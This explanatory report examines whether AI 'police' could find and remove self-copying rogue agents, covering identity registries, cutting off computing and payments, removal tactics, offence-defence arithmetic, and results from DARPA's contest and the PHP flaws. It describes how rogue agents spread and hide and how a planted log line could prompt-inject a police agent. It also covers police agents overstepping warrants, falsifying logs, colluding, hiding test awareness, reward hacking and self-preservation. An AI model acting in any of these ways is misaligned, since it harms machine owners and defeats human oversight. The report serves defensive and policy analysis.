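*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's credentials should cover only specified actions, expire after a set time and be non-transferable. Expiry is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If an agent's sponsor disappears, the agent still loses access when its credentials expire.

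A self-sovereign agent has no sponsor to renew its credential, so someone would have to decide on what grounds it could hold one. Qu and colleagues discuss giving such agents a limited legal status, under which courts could fine them and the law could require them to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that full legal personhood might let developers shift the blame for harm onto their agents. They would therefore allow an agent's funds to be seized while keeping the people who enable or profit from the agent liable.

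*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a public registry for "A-corps", proposed legal entities through which agents would do business. To identify itself, an agent would sign its credential with a secret key, and the other party would check the signature against the registry in milliseconds, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. The signature proves only that the signer has the key, so a thief with the key would pass the check, and so would an agent that had turned to crime since it registered.

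Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites. The certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones. If a certificate is easy to get, the agents that most need to look honest will have the strongest reason to get one.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that are guaranteed to be unique and that an agent's software can generate cryptographically, without a central provider. But one operator could generate thousands of them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem. A registry can limit people to one identity each by checking their faces or fingerprints, but agents have no bodies and are easy to copy. The paper suggests that a registry might instead rely on technical fingerprints of the model, statements from operators, or deposits that an agent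 would forfeit for misbehaviour. A deposit would at least make each extra identity cost something.

Ball leaves open whether the identifier should belong to a single instance or to a model family. If it belongs to an instance, a blacklisted agent might start a new copy and register again. If it belongs to the family, one agent's crime could get every self-sovereign instance of the same model blacklisted. Ball offers this as a thought experiment and expects the real threshold to be much higher. He also expects AI agents to do most of the research at AI companies within a few years, and he thinks collective punishment would give them a reason to align their successors well. But it would also weaken the incentive his scheme depends on, because an agent has less reason to obey the law if it can lose everything through another copy's crime.

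Most organisations are far from doing any of this. According to *AI Identity* (2026), only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which are passwords for software, and the rest let agents use credentials meant for people. If ten agents share a key and one goes rogue, the logs may not show which one it was, and revoking the key stops all ten.

### Anonymity and agents that never register

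A system that identifies agents through their users also identifies the users. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the users' names and release them only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The intermediary's records would then attract attackers, because anyone who obtained them could learn whose agents were worth attacking and which services those agents used.

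Ball also wants to protect anonymous speech. A social-media site could confirm that a human had created an account without learning who it was. He would probably not allow anonymous customers to rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA. This distinction is sensible because a spreading agent needs large-scale computing, and few people need it to speak freely.

A rogue agent has little reason to register, and an identity scheme affects unregistered agents only if businesses refuse to serve them. Chan and colleagues point out that refusing is difficult for any business that also deals with ordinary software, which has no such IDs. An agent can also pose as a person. Tang and Saadé consider the usual defences insufficient, including the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, because an agent's activity can look human.

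To keep unregistered agents out, a business might therefore have to ask all its customers to prove that they are human. An agent could still pay somebody to lend it their identity. Qu and colleagues mention a platform on which agents can already hire people for physical tasks, and lending an identity would be easier than most of these tasks. An identity scheme would make it harder and more expensive for rogue agents to do business, but it would also inconvenience everyone else.

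In the invented case, the bookkeeping firm registered its agent before closing, and the 30 rented copies still present that registration credential. The 16 copies on hijacked servers present none and write to customers as if they were human bookkeepers. On Thursday, a registry official has to decide whether to revoke the one credential or bar every agent built on the same model. She has a few hours, because her order should take effect at the same moment as the measures against the agent's money and computing, and an earlier order would warn the copies. She revokes the single credential, because barring every agent on the model would shut out some 10,000 lawful ones and do nothing about the 16 unregistered copies.

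### Denial of computing and money

Once defenders know which accounts, credentials and payment addresses an agent uses, other companies can use that information to restrict it. A cloud provider can slow the agent's machines, suspend its accounts or, in an emergency, cut the power. A payment company can hold transfers and freeze balances. An exchange can refuse to convert the agent's cryptocurrency into ordinary money. The companies can do all this without breaking into anybody's computer, and they can reverse most of the measures if they have made a mistake.

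Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels" that would make such measures more precise. A bank or a booking site would give agents an entrance separate from the one people use. If a rogue agent started to spread, the company could close the agents' entrance and keep serving its human customers. This would fail if the rogue agent used the human entrance, so Chan and colleagues suggest making the agents' entrance more attractive, with simpler pages and higher limits on use. They think there may be little time to get agents used to a separate entrance, because agents are getting better at using websites built for people.

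Cryptocurrency makes an agent's money harder to control. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls the funds in it, and Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable the wallet through the underlying payment system. Some services already accept cryptocurrency for cloud machines and access to AI models. An agent can therefore earn, save and spend without a bank, as long as it finds customers and suppliers willing to deal with it.

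Qu and colleagues conclude that central control affects how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist. That could still help AI police a lot, because slower copying leaves fewer copies to find.

How easily an agent can be cut off also depends on how its wallets are arranged, and Qu and colleagues describe three possibilities. If all the copies share one wallet with their developer, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the money, and the authorities can put pressure on the developer. If each copy has its own wallet and pays part of its surplus to the developer, it can continue without the developer, but the payments may lead investigators to someone they can hold responsible. If each copy is fully independent, neither route is available. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements to appear earlier because they make money for developers. If they are right,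 the first self-sovereign agents will be easier to cut off than later ones, and early successes might make defenders overconfident.

Agents that run on stolen computing are harder to cut off. Blocking payments won't stop a copy on a hijacked server, because it isn't paying for the server. To shut down AI systems, the US government would also need to know which ones were in use and to work at short notice with the companies that built and ran them, some of them abroad. Participants in all four sessions of RAND's exercise wanted to shut down selected systems but thought that the government's ability to do so was poor.

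In the invented case, the payment company is holding most of the agent's income, but the agent also has $7,200 in a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues cite one model that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, the 30 rented copies would cost about $720 a day, so they could run for about another ten days on the wallet alone. Suspending their cloud accounts would stop them within minutes.

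Twenty-six of the 30 copies run on accounts the agent opened itself. The other four run on an account it hijacked from a dental practice, which keeps its appointment system there. A manager at the cloud provider has to decide whether to suspend that account too. If no one acts against the agent first, she has most of Thursday to phone the practice and move the appointment system elsewhere. Once the first 26 copies disappear, she may have only an hour or two before the other four start to move, given how fast copies spread in the experiments by Air and colleagues. Defenders should therefore make as many of their decisions as they can before taking any step the agent would notice.

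### Removal

The simplest way to remove a copy of a rogue agent is to have the owner of the machine delete it. Defenders first need to know where the copy is and how to recognise it. The weights may not be enough to identify it, because an agent built on a downloadable model has the same weights as thousands of lawful agents. Defenders would also have to look for its own keys, memory and instructions, which each new copy needs to continue the old one's work.

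Some owners will not answer, and some machines will be in countries that refuse to help. Participants in every session of the RAND exercise wanted to attack the rogue agents directly but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that might reach the remaining copies. He considers them, like the electromagnetic pulse and the internet shutdown, only for an extreme crisis. He discusses what they would need but not how to build them.

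"Digital vermin" would starve the rogue AI instead of deleting it. They would be self-copying programs that spread to the same machines and used up the computing power there on pointless calculations. Vermeer credits the concept to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who originally imagined digital organisms that had escaped from a simulation and gone feral. The comparison is with a pest released into an ecosystem that one species has begun to dominate. Vermeer lists three requirements:

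- enough hacking ability to establish themselves on new systems and run programs there;
- enough ability to modify themselves that they can spread to new environments and compete with the rogue AI;
- ideally, a kill switch, so that people could halt or remove them after the crisis.

Vermeer assumes the hacking ability would be available because the rogue AI would already have shown it was possible, though the rogue AI might have secured its machines against intruders. He is less sure that the vermin could adapt fast enough to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. He treats the kill switch as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it, and because recovery might have to wait until the emergency was over.

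Digital vermin could help defenders because they might not need to recognise the rogue AI; they could take computing power wherever they went. But this would also harm the owners of those machines and every lawful program running on them. Once the vermin had spread, people would have little control over their copying. They would therefore not be domesticated agents, and it would be a stretch to call them police.

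Hunter/killer AI, which would find and remove the rogue AI itself, is closer to what most supporters of AI police have in mind. Vermeer gives three requirements here as well:

- the same ability to enter new systems and keep running there;
- enough capability to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power;
- continued human control, or effective alignment with people.

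As mentioned earlier, he doubts that the last two are compatible.

Hunter/killer AI would also depend on good attribution, because mistaking something else on a machine for the rogue AI could destroy a lawful agent or damage the owner's systems. An opponent might cause such mistakes on purpose. For example, if a rogue agent planted traces of itself in a hospital's software, a hunter that attacked the software without further checks could do the hospital more harm than the rogue agent had.

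AI police would have difficulty knowing whether they had removed every copy of a rogue agent. A running copy uses electricity and sends traffic, but a stored file of weights does neither, and a person or another program could start it again months later. In July 2026, OpenAI at first missed one of the models it was trying to shut down, even though it was searching its own computers. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first and then restricting the internet to limit further spread, which might contain the remaining copies but would not find them.

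In the invented case, the cloud providers stop all 30 rented copies on Thursday evening, and defenders warn the owners of the 16 hijacked servers. Twelve owners delete their copies by Friday. The other four do not reply. A judge must then decide whether a police agent may enter their machines without permission. This has some precedent, since the US Department of Justice has used a warrant to remove malware from hundreds of victims' computers. The rogue agent took over only one new server between Monday and Thursday, so the judge can probably spend a day on the question. She might allow the police agent to delete the copies but forbid it to read the owners' other files.

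A faster agent would leave no time for such a hearing. If each copy took over another server every ten minutes, four copies would become 256 within an hour, and no judge could consider the machines one by one. RAND's participants wanted rules of engagement for such threats to be prepared before a crisis. People would have to decide in advance what evidence identifies a copy, which machines a police agent may enter, what it may delete there and when it must stop. During the attack, they could do little more than watch the police agent or call it off.

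## Whether the defending AIs would be strong enough

AI police could have clear rules and quick judges and still lose to a rogue agent. The agent might have more computing power, copy itself faster than the police can remove the copies, or use methods the law forbids the police to use. Nobody has yet tested AI police against a rogue agent that was resisting removal, so the case for and against them rests on simple models, arguments about attack and defence, and results from computer security.

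### The strength condition

The simplest condition for winning comes from Hendrycks. An AI Leviathan works only as long as no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. The real requirement is stricter, because some of the others will stay out of the coalition. If a rogue agent has a share *r* of the total strength of all AIs, the others have 1 − *r* between them, and the fraction of that remainder that joins must be greater than

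*r* ÷ (1 − *r*).

If a rogue agent has 30% of total strength, the coalition needs more than about 43% of the remaining strength to win (0.30 ÷ 0.70). If the agent has 45%, the coalition needs more than about 82% (0.45 ÷ 0.55), so a company or country with a fifth of the remaining strength could prevent a win by staying out. If the agent has 50%, the coalition cannot win even if everybody joins.

Hendrycks thinks one AI might well get that far ahead, because power is often concentrated at the top. His example is that eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of the world's population. But an agent that supports itself through freelance work or fraud would have far less than 30% of the world's AI strength. The condition matters mainly if an agent takes over a leading company's data centres, or if a developer refuses to restrain its own system.

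The formula also assumes that the AIs' strengths add up, which they may not. A thousand weak chess programs do not combine into a strong one, and a coalition of weaker AIs, however large, might fail to understand a cleverer opponent's plans. Hendrycks similarly suggests that it may be hard to find a weapon that evens the odds against an AI with few vulnerabilities.

### The offence–defence balance

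Equal strength is the right threshold only if attack and defence are equally hard. The offence–defence balance compares the effort an attack takes with the effort needed to stop it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) contrasts the rule of thumb in land warfare that an invading force must be three times as large as the defending one with the common belief that the attacker has the advantage in computer security.

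The formula can include the balance as a multiplier. If the coalition needs *k* units of strength to match each unit of the rogue agent's, the fraction of the remaining strength that must join is *k* × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). The table gives the result for three values of *k*.

| Rogue agent's share of total strength | Defence three times easier (*k* = 1/3) | Equally hard (*k* = 1) | Defence twice as hard (*k* = 2) |
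|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 11% | 22% |
| 30% | 14% | 43% | 86% |
| 45% | 27% | 82% | impossible |

A modest coalition can hold off even a very strong rogue agent if defence is three times easier than attack. But if defence is twice as hard as attack, a rogue agent with just over a third of the total strength beats everyone else combined.

Nobody knows the true value of *k*, and there may be no single value. Lohn collected nine arguments that the attacker has the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that the defender does. Attackers need only one success, and they choose whom to strike and when. Defenders have more bureaucracy and have to keep their systems running reliably. But defenders also decide how their networks are laid out, can watch what happens on them and can recover from damage. Attackers have to get through every layer, which takes time.

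Lohn then considered how advances in AI would affect each argument. AI would strengthen some and weaken others, and he concluded that there is no single answer to whether it favours attack or defence. This is partly because writers define the balance differently, for example by what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how tempting it is to attack. Even spending is hard to measure, since estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million.

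The two sides can also swap roles during a hunt. A rogue agent is the attacker when it breaks into a server, but once inside, it can fix the flaw that let it in. A police agent that wants to remove it without the owner's help must then break in itself. Strong defences therefore slow a rogue agent's spread but also make it harder to remove. A cooperative owner can solve the second problem by wiping the machine or unplugging it, so AI police would do best where machines are secure and their owners cooperate.

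### Removing copies faster than they spread

Most rogue agents would probably be much weaker than the defenders and would survive by spreading and hiding. The defenders would then need to remove copies faster than each agent makes them. The figures below are an illustration and not a forecast.

Suppose the copies of a rogue agent double every 10 days when nobody interferes. Each copy then makes a new one about every 14 days on average (10 ÷ ln 2 = 14.4), which is longer than the doubling time because the new copies soon start making copies too. If defenders remove copies after an average of less than about 14 days, each copy leaves less than one replacement on average, and the number of copies falls. If removal takes longer, the number grows.

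Only just meeting the condition would not help defenders much. With 10,000 copies and an average lifetime of 10 days, the population would take about 300 days to fall to a single copy, giving the agent plenty of time to find better hiding places. With an average lifetime of five days, it would take about 70 days. Slower copying would also help. If the copies doubled every 20 days instead of every 10, defenders would have about 29 days to remove the average copy.

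Hidden copies are a harder problem. Suppose defenders find and remove 9,900 of the 10,000 copies in one day but cannot find the other 100. If those 100 double every 10 days, there will be 10,000 copies again after about 66 days.

This assumes that new copies are as hard to find as the old ones. If they were easy to find and lasted five days on average, the 100 hidden copies would sustain only about 50 others at any time. The more pessimistic first assumption is more realistic for software, since a new copy usually has the old one's method of hiding. Removal also leaves behind the copies that hide best, which is the kind of natural selection Hendrycks warns about.

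But during those 66 days the defenders would have 9,900 captured copies to study, and anything they learned about how the agent hides could expose the rest. The copying would also slow once the agent ran short of chips or money. So a rogue agent that survives the first sweep could still be defeated, but defenders have to keep paying for the search long after the visible threat has gone.

### Byrnes's case that good AIs would fail

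Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that well-behaved AGIs, even strong and fast ones, would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from out-of-control AGIs. Attack may be easier than defence, and the defenders may lack resources. People may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them do what defence requires. The defenders may also have to prevent dangerous AGIs from being created, which is harder than fighting them one at a time.

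A lack of trust can limit even a defender that deserves to be trusted. Suppose a loyal AI police agent asks every bank for access to its network to look for a rogue agent. The banks have good reason to refuse because they cannot verify that the police agent is loyal, so it may be kept out of networks that the rogue agent enters without permission.

The Existential Risks Observatory makes a similar argument about the law in a LessWrong post. A defending AI that does what its owners want has to stay within the law, because they would be liable if it didn't. A rogue agent can spread to any server it can break into, deceive people and hire helpers with stolen money. Even if a defender knows that a machine holds a rogue agent, it may need approval from the machine's owner to act. Without it, perhaps only an official police AI could act, depending on the country, and only if the rogue agent was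 breaking the law. If an AI took over without doing anything illegal, nobody could lawfully stop it.

The law also helps defenders, as the Observatory acknowledges. They can have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities without stealing or hiding. A cloud company can suspend a rogue agent's account in minutes, while the agent may need days to replace it. Legal limits therefore handicap defenders most when a machine's owner is absent or unwilling to help, or when a country does not cooperate. Governments could reduce this handicap by giving police agents more legal powers, though the Observatory warns that looser rules could also be dangerous.

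The post also questions the common hope that many imperfect defences will add up to a good one. Suppose an attack has to get past three independent defences that each stop 90% of attempts. Only one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, but a rogue agent that made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The Observatory adds what it calls the single domain theorem: if an attacker can win in one domain that is enough for a takeover, defences in other domains do not matter. For example, good network security would not help much against an AI that could design and release a deadly enough virus.

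This is true almost by definition, and the disagreement is over whether any such domain exists. The worry is serious for an AI capable of building weapons of mass destruction. It is a much weaker objection to policing ordinary rogue agents, because each successful break-in gains them only one more server. Defenders can tolerate many break-ins as long as they remove copies fast enough.

Whether these defences work also depends on how capable the rogue agents become. One reader of the post replied that they could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far better than people, so they would add only months or years of safety. That time could still be valuable if people used it to find something better.

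Byrnes does not expect better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society to solve the problem. He sees three approaches that might work: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that people cannot correct, or building an enormous system of defence after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of them, partly because responsible developers would be reluctant to use their AGIs aggressively. He therefore concludes that AI police might win, but perhaps only if people gave them a degree of freedom that most people would find alarming.

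### Restraint and effectiveness

An AI is corrigible if it lets authorised people correct it, restrict it or shut it down. Byrnes's second option gives up corrigibility for a stronger defence. For a similar reason, Vermeer doubts that hunter/killer AI could win while remaining under human control. He considers adding a second AI as a guardrail, but this might restrict the hunter/killer AI so much that it lost.

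The usual reply is that defenders can openly use far more computing than a rogue agent that has to scrounge for it. If the guardrails made a police agent use four times as much computing for each task, defenders with 100 times the rogue agent's computing could still do 25 times as much work. Vermeer points out that this works only if more computing makes the police agent more capable.

More computing power would clearly help with some of the work. Thousands of agents can search thousands of networks at once, and a guardrail AI can check each proposed deletion in seconds if it has enough chips. But more computing power can't make a foreign court sit sooner or an owner return a call. In the illustration above, the number of copies falls only if defenders delete the average copy within 14 days. Six days to find a copy and six more to get permission to delete it would total 12, which is fast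 enough, but if permission took 15 days, the number of copies would grow even if the search were instant.

Restraint does conflict with effectiveness, but how much depends on the kind of restraint people impose. Defenders with a large advantage in computing can run as many automated checks as they like, but they may be too slow if many checks make them wait for people. Vermeer and Byrnes are most likely to be right about an opponent that copies itself within minutes, because people could not make a decision in time.

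### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best measurements of AI as a defender come from finding and fixing software flaws. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year contest for this called the AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, describes its August 2025 final as the largest evaluation of autonomous flaw-finding. The seven finalist teams had built systems that used large language models to find and patch flaws without human help.

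In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software, and the competing AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. In the final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. By comparison, companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a single flaw.

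The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in programs written in Java but none of the six in programs written in C, an older language that underlies much of the internet. But six is a small sample, and the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. The systems ran on 2025 models, so AI could do at least this well now.

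Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 worth of access to their models. AI companies could help defenders more by letting them use a strong new model before anyone else, so they can fix flaws before attackers start looking for them. That would work against criminals who have to wait for the public release, but not against a rogue agent that escapes from the developer's own tests, where the newest models run first. The July 2026 attack began in such a test.

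### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A messier case followed in October 2026, when the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, in one of them, a request that used up its allotted memory at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP would later treat as complete. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use this to run programs on the server without logging in.

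People had known about the weakness for two years. Tolmo, the security engineer who wrote *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, helped audit PHP in 2024 and reported two problems in the same code, one of them only as a crash. According to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026), the bugs found in 2024 stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, three teams independently turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks. By then, studying the unchanged code took much less effort.

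The repair took longer than the discovery. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Calif found the attack in early August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The public fix came about ten weeks later, changing roughly 200 files and adding more than 10,000 lines of code. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), the PHP Foundation said that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had delayed work on one of the flaws for months. The systems in DARPA's contest wrote patches in 45 minutes, but those patches did not need anyone's approval or risk breaking most of the world's websites.

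The PHP Foundation and the researchers gave the fix to the biggest web hosts before announcing it. Details leaked a day before the release, and Calif published a video of its own attack by mistake, but no wave of break-ins followed. Whittaker credits the early, secret distribution of the fix, though he also thinks the defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. The security analyst Sanabria wrote in late October that attackers had struck decoy servers but that he had seen no evidence of real breaches. He added that the public attack programs did not seem to work.

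*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. AI may have found them first, but some attackers knew about them before most defenders could install the fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the fix was released. Those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Many servers remained unpatched at the end of October. By December, people in the industry were debating whether the response had been an overreaction, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

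### From fixing software to fighting an agent

These results are good evidence that AI can close some of the openings through which rogue agents spread. In the illustration, if the agent spread only by breaking into machines and defenders secured half the machines it could reach, the doubling time might rise from 10 days to about 20, giving defenders twice as long to find each copy. This hardening is useful whether or not anyone also builds AI police. The PHP case suggests that its speed depends mostly on how quickly maintainers, web hosts and website owners test and install the fixes.

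The results are much weaker evidence of how well AIs could hunt a rogue agent. A flaw in a program stays where it is while defenders look for it, and they can test patches on a spare machine as often as they like. A rogue agent can notice the first attempt to stop it and move. In DARPA's final, the organisers also knew where the planted flaws were, so they could score the systems exactly. Police agents would have no list of a rogue agent's copies, and they might not know whether they had found 99% of them or half.

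Some rogue agents would not need software flaws. An agent that uses a borrowed identity and money from fraud to rent cloud machines can run on perfectly secure computers. Skill at finding flaws also helps attackers as much as defenders. Attackers can use a published fix to work out where the flaw is, and Arghire reports that attempts to exploit PHP servers became widespread soon after the patches were released.

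The closest thing to a real contest between defending AIs and rogue agents is still the July 2026 attack, which Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents cut off about two days after the break-in began. The episode is encouraging about detection, but it was a weak test of removal because the intruders took no steps to survive a shutdown and many of their runs had already stopped.

### Tricking the defenders

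A strong police agent is also a valuable target. Vermeer warns that a rogue AI could exploit vulnerabilities in the tools used against it. A police agent would have access to far more machines than most programs, and an attacker who gained control of it could reach those machines without breaking into each one.

The attacker might not need to break into the police agent. Agents built on language models receive their instructions as text, and they also read logs, files and messages. A model can treat the text it reads as instructions, and security researchers call attacks that exploit this prompt injection. A rogue agent could write a line into a server's log stating that the maintenance team had confirmed an infection on 400 other machines and wanted them wiped. A police agent that didn't check the claim might wipe them, and the owners would blame the police agent.

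The July attack gives some reason to take this seriously, since hundreds of agents acted on messages from agents they knew nothing about. Nobody had trained those agents as police to resist such messages, and careful training might help. But police agents would have to read whatever rogue agents left behind in order to find them.

Small error rates matter at this scale. If police agents inspected a million machines and wrongly judged one in 10,000 to be infected, they would wipe 100 clean machines even without an attacker's interference. If a rogue agent could raise the error rate to one in 100 by planting false evidence, the police would wipe 10,000 clean machines, as many as the rogue agent occupied in the illustration.

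Defenders could guard against this by backing up each machine before changing it, and by requiring a second AI from a different developer to confirm the evidence independently. Both measures mostly require computing and storage, which defenders have. Defenders could also cap the number of machines that the police agents may wipe in a day, which would limit the damage even if every other safeguard failed. But the cap has to be high enough for the police agents to remove rogue copies faster than new ones start. A limit of 500 a day would protect owners well, but it would be too low against 10,000 copies that double every 10 days, because they start about 700 new ones a day.

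## Whether the police would stay loyal, and to whom

Suppose the judge in the invented case lets a police agent delete copies of the bookkeeping agent from four servers but forbids it to read the owners' other files. By evening, the log shows only four deletions, but it could be incomplete or false. A misaligned police agent might have read the files anyway, to make sure it found every trace, and left that out of the log. A colluding agent might have kept one copy running and recorded it as deleted. An obedient agent might have wiped a political opponent's files on the orders of the official in charge and logged them as the fourth copy.

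These failures need different remedies, and some of them conflict. For example, training an AI to obey the people in charge makes it less likely to pursue its own goals, but more useful to any of those people who want to misuse it.

### Misaligned police

A police agent can be misaligned without having a secret plan. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses four incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. In three, a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. In the fourth, British government testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

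Both faults would be worse in a police agent, which has a narrow task and permission to enter other people's machines. If it has orders to clear a network by midnight and finds one server outside its warrant, it might enter anyway, reasoning that the owner would surely agree. Its training could encourage this. Removed copies are easy to count, so a developer might reward police agents for each removal, and they might learn to wipe doubtful cases too.

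Testing before deployment would catch some of this, but an AI that can recognise a test could behave well until the test is over. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software changed how the engine ran during an emissions test. An AI could also pass honestly and change later, if greater power made selfish behaviour more useful for its other goals.

There is already evidence that models recognise tests without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to turn a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into text. One copy of the model learns to describe the numbers in words, and another learns to rebuild the numbers from the description. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must carry much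 of the same information. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

Inspectors can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

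This makes monitors that read internal activity more important. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes detectors the company built that can pick it up while the model is working. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, as a police agent would if it padded its count of removals.

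But these monitors are still being developed. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy them. One reason for caution is that the training behind the text descriptions rewards accurate reconstruction of the numbers but does not directly reward truthful explanations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. For now, a government that deployed AI police would have to assume its monitors would miss some misconduct, and limit the damage a police agent could do before anyone noticed.

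### Diffusion of responsibility

Police AIs would probably work in teams. One agent might search network records, another identify the rogue agent, and a third delete its copies. A team like this can behave badly even if each member would behave well alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause.

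Their clearest experiment was about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single agent or a team had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a patient with untreated sepsis would die. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

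No program could meet both the treatment target and the cost target. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated no one unnecessarily, it would cost about $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see whether the agents would give up lives or money.

In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders each wrote one part. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for the other two models.

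Greater capability did not always make teams worse. In another task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a developer can't tell how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on another task.

The researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts of each run to find out what had gone wrong. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that the program was harming patients, or tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents. Coders tended to finish their own parts and leave the rest to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility when people do it.

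Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to about 4 points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the original difference. They accounted for much less of the difference on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what the whole program had to do to be safe, and to appoint one coder as safety lead with authority to change any part of the program. This combination raised the safety score on the sepsis task by about 32 points over an ordinary team. The safety lead alone raised it by about 26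 points, though the gain varied across models. The document alone raised it by about 15, apparently because it made the coders more cautious.

A police force could easily copy this remedy by making one agent responsible for checking the warrant against the final list of machines and giving it the power to stop the deletion. But that agent's misalignment would then matter most. The teams in the experiment were also trying to cooperate, and nobody was trying to corrupt the safety lead.

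Ordinary review failed, but every reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed, and all the models were Claude models. The failure therefore does not show that outside checks are useless. A police force could use a reviewer from another developer, which might detect different problems.

### Whether AIs would seek to dominate

None of these failures requires an AI that seeks power. Whether such AIs will arise is disputed, and the answer affects how likely police AIs are to jointly turn against people.

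Human Progress argues that intelligence alone gives an AI no particular goals. Animals are often selfish and aggressive because natural selection favoured whatever survived, but customers want friendly, accurate AIs, and companies quickly correct those that aren't. The essay recommends selecting for desirable traits much more strongly than dog breeders have, so that AIs never resist being switched off or reprogrammed and have no instinct for self-preservation.

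Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more detailed reason, which is that language models don't have the needs that living things have. Living things must keep repairing and feeding themselves or they die, so a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. Natural selection also gave animals inner warnings, such as a bitter taste that makes them spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen argues that language models, which produce text for people and get their goals from users' prompts, lack the drives for survival and dominance that stories of AI takeover assume.

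This argument is strongest for a chatbot that waits for a question and weaker for a self-sovereign agent, which has to earn enough to pay for its computing or stop running. Copies that are better at keeping themselves running will become more common, whatever their developers wanted. Police agents would fall between the two, because people would pay for their computing but rogue agents would attack them. A police agent that did nothing to protect itself would not last long, so developers would have a good reason to build in some of the self-preservation that Human Progress argues against.

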